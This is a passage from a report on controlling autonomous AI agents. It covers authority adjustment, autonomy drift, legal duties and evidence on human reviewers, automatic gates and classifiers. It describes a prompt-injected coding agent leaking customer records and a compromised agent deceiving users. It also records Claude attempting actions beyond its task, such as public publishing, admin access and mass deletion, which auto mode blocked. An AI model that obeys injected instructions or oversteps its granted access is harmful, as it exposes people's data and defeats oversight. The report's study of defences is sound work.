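### Adjusting authority while the agent runs

Both approaches mainly set limits in advance. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes changing an agent's authority during operation, up to a maximum set by the person or organisation that delegates the work. The software tracks the evidence that justifies the agent's current authority. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present conditions.

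Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests under assumptions about how volatile the market would be. During a severe market disruption, the tests no longer apply, though they may still be valid for the conditions they assumed. The software then reduces the agent's authority, perhaps by lowering its trading limits, requiring approval or limiting it to recommendations. The software can restore that authority later, but never above the ceiling.

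An order may already be waiting in a queue when the agent's authority is reduced. The software therefore gives each state of that authority a version number. If the software approved the order under version 41 and the agent has less authority under version 42, a checkpoint rejects the order before it takes effect.

The same reasoning applies when someone turns off a coding agent's approvals. The provider's tests with approvals on remain valid but don't cover how the company now runs the agent. The software could limit the agent to reading files until someone tests the new setting.

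Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests covered reducing and restoring authority, leaving it alone after irrelevant changes, and rejecting outdated orders. Shajari presents the results as evidence about one implementation in one field, not as proof that the method prevents harmful behaviour. The method also depends on someone recording what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody recorded that the coding agent's tests assumed human approval, switching approvals off might not reduce the agent's authority.

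### How autonomy drifts

An agent can become more autonomous without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a coding agent uses 40 kinds of command, and an engineer permanently approves two of them each working day to avoid seeing the same request again. After 20 working days, the agent no longer asks about any of them, even though it is still set to require approval for commands. A company could detect this by tracking the share of actions that run without a fresh approval.

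Scheduling can have a similar effect. When developers run Claude Code in Manual mode through Anthropic's developer kit, Claude Code denies actions that need approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve them. Anthropic suggests adding rules that allow the actions or starting in auto mode. A developer whose overnight job keeps failing has an obvious reason to write a very broad allow rule.

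An agent may also gain tools and credentials one at a time, or create sub-agents. The Five Eyes agencies warn that operators can't always see these chains of delegation, so someone who checks only the main agent's approvals may miss much of the work.

If an agent relies on its model to judge when it is uncertain, a model update can change how often the agent asks for help. A more confident model might ask half as often under the same settings. The update would not affect approval gates enforced by other software.

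Product updates can change autonomy too. Before version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, some runs could start in auto mode if the software hadn't fetched Anthropic's feature flags, which let a provider switch functions on or off remotely. This could happen when a customer had disabled telemetry, the reporting of usage data. A company that disabled telemetry for privacy might have given its agent more autonomy as a side effect.

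### Which changes should trigger reassessment?

IMDA recommends a light review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full governance review for model updates or adjustments to autonomy. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between changes that void a profile, changes that require repeating only some tests, and changes that have no effect. Repeating only the relevant tests is more practical for models that change every few weeks, since a company that required a full review each time might stop doing the reviews properly.

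The table suggests how a company could apply these ideas to a coding agent.

| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Someone removes an approval step or chooses a more permissive mode | Review the affected actions before the change takes effect |
| A user permanently approves a command | Check what else the approval would allow, and make it expire |
| The agent gets a new tool or wider credentials | Assess them together with its existing access |
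| The agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event | Check who can trigger it and who will answer its requests |
| The agent can create sub-agents | Check what access it can pass on and whether the logs cover them |
| The provider updates the model | Repeat tests of errors, attacks and requests for help |
| The provider updates the product | Compare the settings in force before and after |
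| A test system gets live data | Reassess the possible harm, even if the agent is unchanged |
| Someone tightens a limit | Record it, and check that essential work can continue |

Software should detect as many of these changes as possible, because engineers will not report the shortcuts they take in a hurry.

### Three ways to divide the duties

Suppose a provider sells a coding agent that asks for approval before running each command. An engineer at a software company turns approvals off to meet a deadline and runs the agent on a laptop that stores the password to the customer database. The agent reads a bug report containing a hidden instruction, follows it, and sends customers' records to an attacker.

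The provider could be responsible for securing the highest autonomy setting it offers. For example, it could let the agent run without approvals only in a sandbox with no network access and no saved passwords. This would have stopped the theft even though the engineer was careless. It would also protect freelancers and small firms that have no administrator. But some legitimate work needs network access, and the provider can't know how sensitive each customer's systems are. If the setting were too restrictive, the engineer might switch to a less secure product.

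A second approach, which Feng and colleagues propose, is for the provider to obtain a certificate for a maximum level of autonomy. If the certificate covered only use with approvals on, it would show that the engineer had exceeded the certified level, which could help settle a dispute. It wouldn't stop the theft unless the software refused to run above that level. A certificate that covered use without approvals still wouldn't apply to the engineer's laptop if the certifier had assumed an isolated machine.

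The provider could instead supply controls and leave the deployer to apply them. The company could then have disabled the permissive mode for all its engineers and kept the database password off their laptops. This arrangement suits deployers with security staff who know which systems matter. It fails if nobody uses the controls, which is likely when there is a long list of optional settings. The provider could also blame the deployer for almost any incident by pointing to a setting the deployer had missed.

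A fair division would give each duty to the party that can carry it out.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider | Ship a safe default, test every setting it sells, supply a lock that works, and warn customers before a default changes |
| Deployer | Choose the setting, limit credentials, lock out modes it doesn't need, and review changes |
| User | Stay within the deployer's limits and report problems |

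In this example, the company bears most of the responsibility if the provider supplied an effective lock and clearly explained the risk. If there was no lock, or an update had silently removed it, the provider bears much more of it. Blaming the engineer alone would be a poor answer in either case, because both organisations could expect some users to switch approvals off.

### What Article 25 of the EU AI Act settles

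Under Article 25, a company takes on the legal duties of a provider for another company's AI system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

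A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose it was assessed for. For example, an agent that screens job applicants might need a recruiter's approval for each rejection. If the provider assessed the agent only with approvals on, a deployer that removes them has probably made a substantial modification, because human oversight is one of the requirements. The deployer would then become the provider. If the original assessment covered both settings, the change was foreseen and the original provider would normally keep its role.

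The case is harder when a provider includes the switch but tells customers not to use it. The deployer could argue that the provider must have foreseen the use of a switch it supplied, and the provider could reply that its assessment never covered that use. Article 25 doesn't mention autonomy settings, so it doesn't settle the dispute. It may also give providers a reason to leave permissive settings out of their assessments while continuing to sell them. Other parts of the Act limit this tactic, because providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and deployers must follow the instructions.

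Article 25 would rarely apply to the coding agent, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and switching off approvals doesn't change the agent's purpose. Contracts, liability law and data protection law, not Article 25, determine who compensates the customers whose records the agent leaked.

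## What evidence is there that these controls work?

The case for matching controls to autonomy depends on three separate claims, and evidence for one of them doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | What a direct test would compare |
|---|---|
| Greater autonomy raises risk | The same agent doing the same work with the same permissions, under different amounts of human approval |
| The controls assigned to higher tiers reduce risk | Highly autonomous agents with and without those controls |
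| Tiered controls do better than one baseline | Similar organisations with equal budgets, some grading their controls by tier and others applying one set to every agent |

Researchers have tested individual controls, mainly approval gates and automatic checks. None of the studies discussed below varies autonomy alone, tests all of a tier's controls together, or compares tiers against the same baseline, though others may.

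### Does more autonomy cause more harm?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, as well as interactive Claude Code sessions, where Anthropic can follow a task from start to finish. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026. A Claude model scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls.

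| What the agents did | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moved containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Anthropic chose these groups from the extremes, so they show that risk and autonomy can diverge but not how often they do. The study doesn't test whether one raises the other, and a correlation wouldn't show that, because companies may give agents more freedom on jobs they already consider safe.

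The model classified only 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of nearly a million that is still about 8,000 actions. It also detected some form of human involvement in 73 per cent of calls. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's checks showed that the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

These figures describe one company's customers, and software engineering accounts for almost half of the calls. A long coding job counts many times because each edit is a separate call. The model also rated each call without the whole sequence as context, so it could have rated a harmless-looking step as safe even if a later step leaked the data. Anthropic's staff couldn't check the labels against the underlying records because of privacy rules. They couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were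 real, and they suspect many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

The Claude Code sessions show how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

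Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but they may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more help. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). The interruptions show that users were paying some attention, but not that they would stop a harmful action in time.

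Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to testing whether autonomy raises risk. It compares manual approval with auto mode, which replaces most approvals with a classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, as did 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

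The agents with more autonomy therefore did less harm, at least among the flagged sessions. But auto mode adds a control as well as removing one, and users who chose it may have had different skills or tasks. A model also graded the harm. The comparison can't isolate the effect of autonomy, but it suggests that the effect depends on what replaces the approvals. If nothing replaces them, harm should rise by roughly the amount reviewers would have prevented.

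### How many harmful actions do reviewers catch?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of about 93 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so these high rates don't show that people review badly. But many users avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

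Experiments are more informative because the researchers know which actions are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke limits the user had set. For example, an agent allowed to send summary totals to an auditor might ask to send a file it had built from the full invoices.

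In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic work to do with an agent that an attacker had turned against them. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice about whom to hire.

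| Reviewers | What they could have caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain's volunteers, with a plain prompt | Six forbidden requests out of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain's volunteers, with the best interface | Six forbidden requests out of 12 | 76% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | Seven actions beyond the task, out of 18 | 60% |
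| Li's participants | Deception by a compromised agent | 8.6% |

The results vary partly because the tasks differ. Reviewers did best when harmful or unwanted requests made up a large share of the total. People who find a problem in every second request have good reason to stay alert, but problems would rarely be that common at work. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal use, but they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Yan's figure also includes actions that people may have wanted. Among those who had to approve each action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

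### Fatigue and misplaced trust

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only some of these approvals, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

Automation bias could explain some of the rest. People who have handed a job to an agent tend to check whether the job is finished, not whether the agent is misleading them. Technical knowledge doesn't reliably help. Li and colleagues found that specialists were more easily deceived in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Sending reviewers fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but a reviewer who trusts the agent too much may not check even one request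 properly.

Reviewers' effort and confidence are poor signs of how well they review an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. An experimental interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate.

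As agents become more capable, people may find it harder to intervene reliably, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the irony of automation. An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue by making an agent send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource and concludes that sending them too many actions can reduce safety.

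Better information does help, but it takes time to read. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 volunteers different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's limits and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
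| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The adjusted estimate was that stating the combined effect reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the data were also compatible with no benefit. Reviewers took roughly twice as long per decision with the best interface as with a short description, and they turned down slightly more legitimate work.

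Low catch rates also weaken the economic case for approval. Under the expected-loss rule, a review that costs $2 saves about $5.20 if reviewers catch half of wrong actions, but only about $1.40, less than its cost, if they catch 13.6 per cent.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

According to IMDA, reviewers who rarely reject or change an agent's actions (a low override rate) may be approving them without checking, and quick responses may reflect automation bias or fatigue.

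As with the coding agent's correction rate, a low override rate can also result from a good agent. The override rate is roughly the share of actions that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch. Suppose two companies each review 1,000 refunds and neither rejects any correct ones.

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed | 10 | 100 |
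| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 9% |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 1 | 91 |

A manager who sees only the 0.9 per cent can't tell these cases apart. If she raises the agent's autonomy on that basis, the first company comes to little harm, but the second gives more autonomy to an unreliable agent. To tell which case she is in, she could plant 100 faulty refunds among the real ones. If the reviewer catches about nine of them, the nine real overrides suggest that the agent proposed about 100 wrong refunds. The estimate is useful only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as real ones.

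Response time gives some evidence of how carefully people review requests. Hossain's volunteers decided fastest and approved the most forbidden requests when they saw the plain prompt. But those who saw the combined effect were faster than those who read a full history, and there is no sign that they decided less well, so a quick answer may mean that the request was clear. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, but this wouldn't help if the whole team had stopped reading the requests.

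The type of request also affects the rate. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may prefer a different approach to the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

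### How well do limits outside the model work?

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate that didn't rely on people. Software outside the agent recorded its tool calls, tracked which files came from which data, and compared each proposed action with the user's limits. It blocked actions that broke those limits or for which it lacked evidence. The team tested two small open-weight models, with 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs for each model and setting.

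| | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Harmful runs, Qwen3 8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Legitimate tasks completed, Llama 3.1 8B | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Legitimate tasks completed, Qwen3 8B | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented nearly nine-tenths of the harm, but it also kept each model from completing four legitimate tasks. Each check typically took 24 milliseconds, compared with 33 seconds for a person using the best interface. In a separate test, the gate blocked 113 of 120 forbidden actions and 7 of 120 harmless ones. Volunteers with the best interface refused 91 of 120 forbidden requests and 17 of 120 harmless ones. The gate did better on both measures, though the comparison is only rough because the cases were different.

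The gate worked well partly because it had an accurate record of everything the agent did, and limits that software could check. When some of that record was missing, harmful runs with the Llama agent rose only from six to eight, but completion of legitimate tasks fell to 76.7 per cent because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't verify. Attacks adapted to the defence caused 12 harmful runs. Keeping a running record of earlier steps mattered most. The full gate detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on several steps, but a version without this running record detected only 16. A company that checks each tool call separately shouldn't expect to match the full gate's detection rate.

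Auto mode's classifier also runs outside the agent's own model, but it is a model too, and its judgements can vary. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6 per cent. Human review would have added very little, since the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

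The classifier's results depend heavily on the test. In synthetic attacks run by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that the miss rate in that test was as high as 81 per cent, partly because 36.8 per cent of actions never went through the classifier. The test preceded the improvements Anthropic reported in August 2026, so its results may not apply to the current version. It still shows that an accurate check can miss a lot if many actions bypass it.

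Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Fewer restrictions | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% of attacks succeeded | 5.83% |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded much less often with automatic review, although Codex's two modes also differ in what the agent can access. So few attacks on the Claude models succeeded without the classifier that the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helps. The difference between models was larger than the difference between settings, so a company can't assume a control will have the same effect on every agent. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

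Even when an automatic check correctly flags an action, the person reviewing it may approve it anyway. In one of Yan's three groups, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. The ten included all seven that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46 per cent of those seven. Blocking all ten would have stopped those seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Losing three necessary steps may be worse than buying an unwanted lounge pass when an assistant is booking a trip, but blocking is probably the better choice for an agent that can delete a customer database.

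*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives some support to prevention. According to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the way people supervised an agent affected how many problematic actions they encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

Replacing approvals with automatic checks doesn't save all of the reviewers' time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the work shifts to defining the agent's authority beforehand, keeping enough evidence to detect problems, and checking the result afterwards. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in business accounts submit about 25 per cent more code changes. That figure doesn't account for the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra changes, and the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it.

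### When an agent can reach more than expected

People choose controls based on the access they think an agent has, and they may underestimate it. Anthropic describes three actions that Claude attempted and auto mode blocked during the company's own work.

| What Claude was doing | What it tried to do |
|---|---|
| Uploading a report to an internal drive, which failed | Publish the report on a public code-sharing site |
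| Setting up read-only access to billing data | Use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account |
| Working through a long session | Stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and delete resources that training jobs were using |

Someone assessing the first two tasks from their descriptions would probably have put them in a low tier, because the upload was internal and the billing access was read-only. But Claude could attempt far more serious actions, which a control chosen only for the described task might not have covered. Before assigning a tier, a company should therefore test what the agent's credentials and network connections allow, including the routes it might try when the normal one fails.

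Anthropic selected these examples to illustrate its classifier's successes, and they don't show how many similar actions it missed. Few ordinary businesses give an agent access to thousands of processes or large training jobs, so the examples provide little evidence of how often a retailer's refund agent would do anything comparable.

### Do tiers do better than one baseline?

The closest evidence comes from another group in Yan's study, in which 35 people set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could always allow that kind of action, always forbid it, or require the assistant to ask first. This is a simple way to vary controls by the consequences of an action, whereas the group that approved every action had the same control for all of them.

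The graded rules stopped 39.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6 per cent when people were asked to approve every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the actions they saw that went beyond the task. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

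The study isn't a fair test of professionally designed tiers. The participants set the rules themselves, without a security team or a formal risk assessment, and the assistant's tools stayed the same. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the group with graded rules instead of randomizing them. The result is still a warning for schemes that rely mainly on an approval gate at a given tier, because classifying an action correctly achieves little if people approve it anyway.

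A proper trial of tiers would be difficult. Liu and colleagues have not validated their tier scores against actual harm, and nobody knows how consistently independent assessors would assign whole agents to tiers, so researchers would first need a scheme that assessors could apply reliably. They would also need data from many sessions, because serious harm is rare. If it occurred in one session in 1,000 under a single baseline, and tiers halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large vendor could collect that many, but a retailer with one refund agent probably couldn't, and would learn more from planting faulty refunds and staging attacks on its own system.
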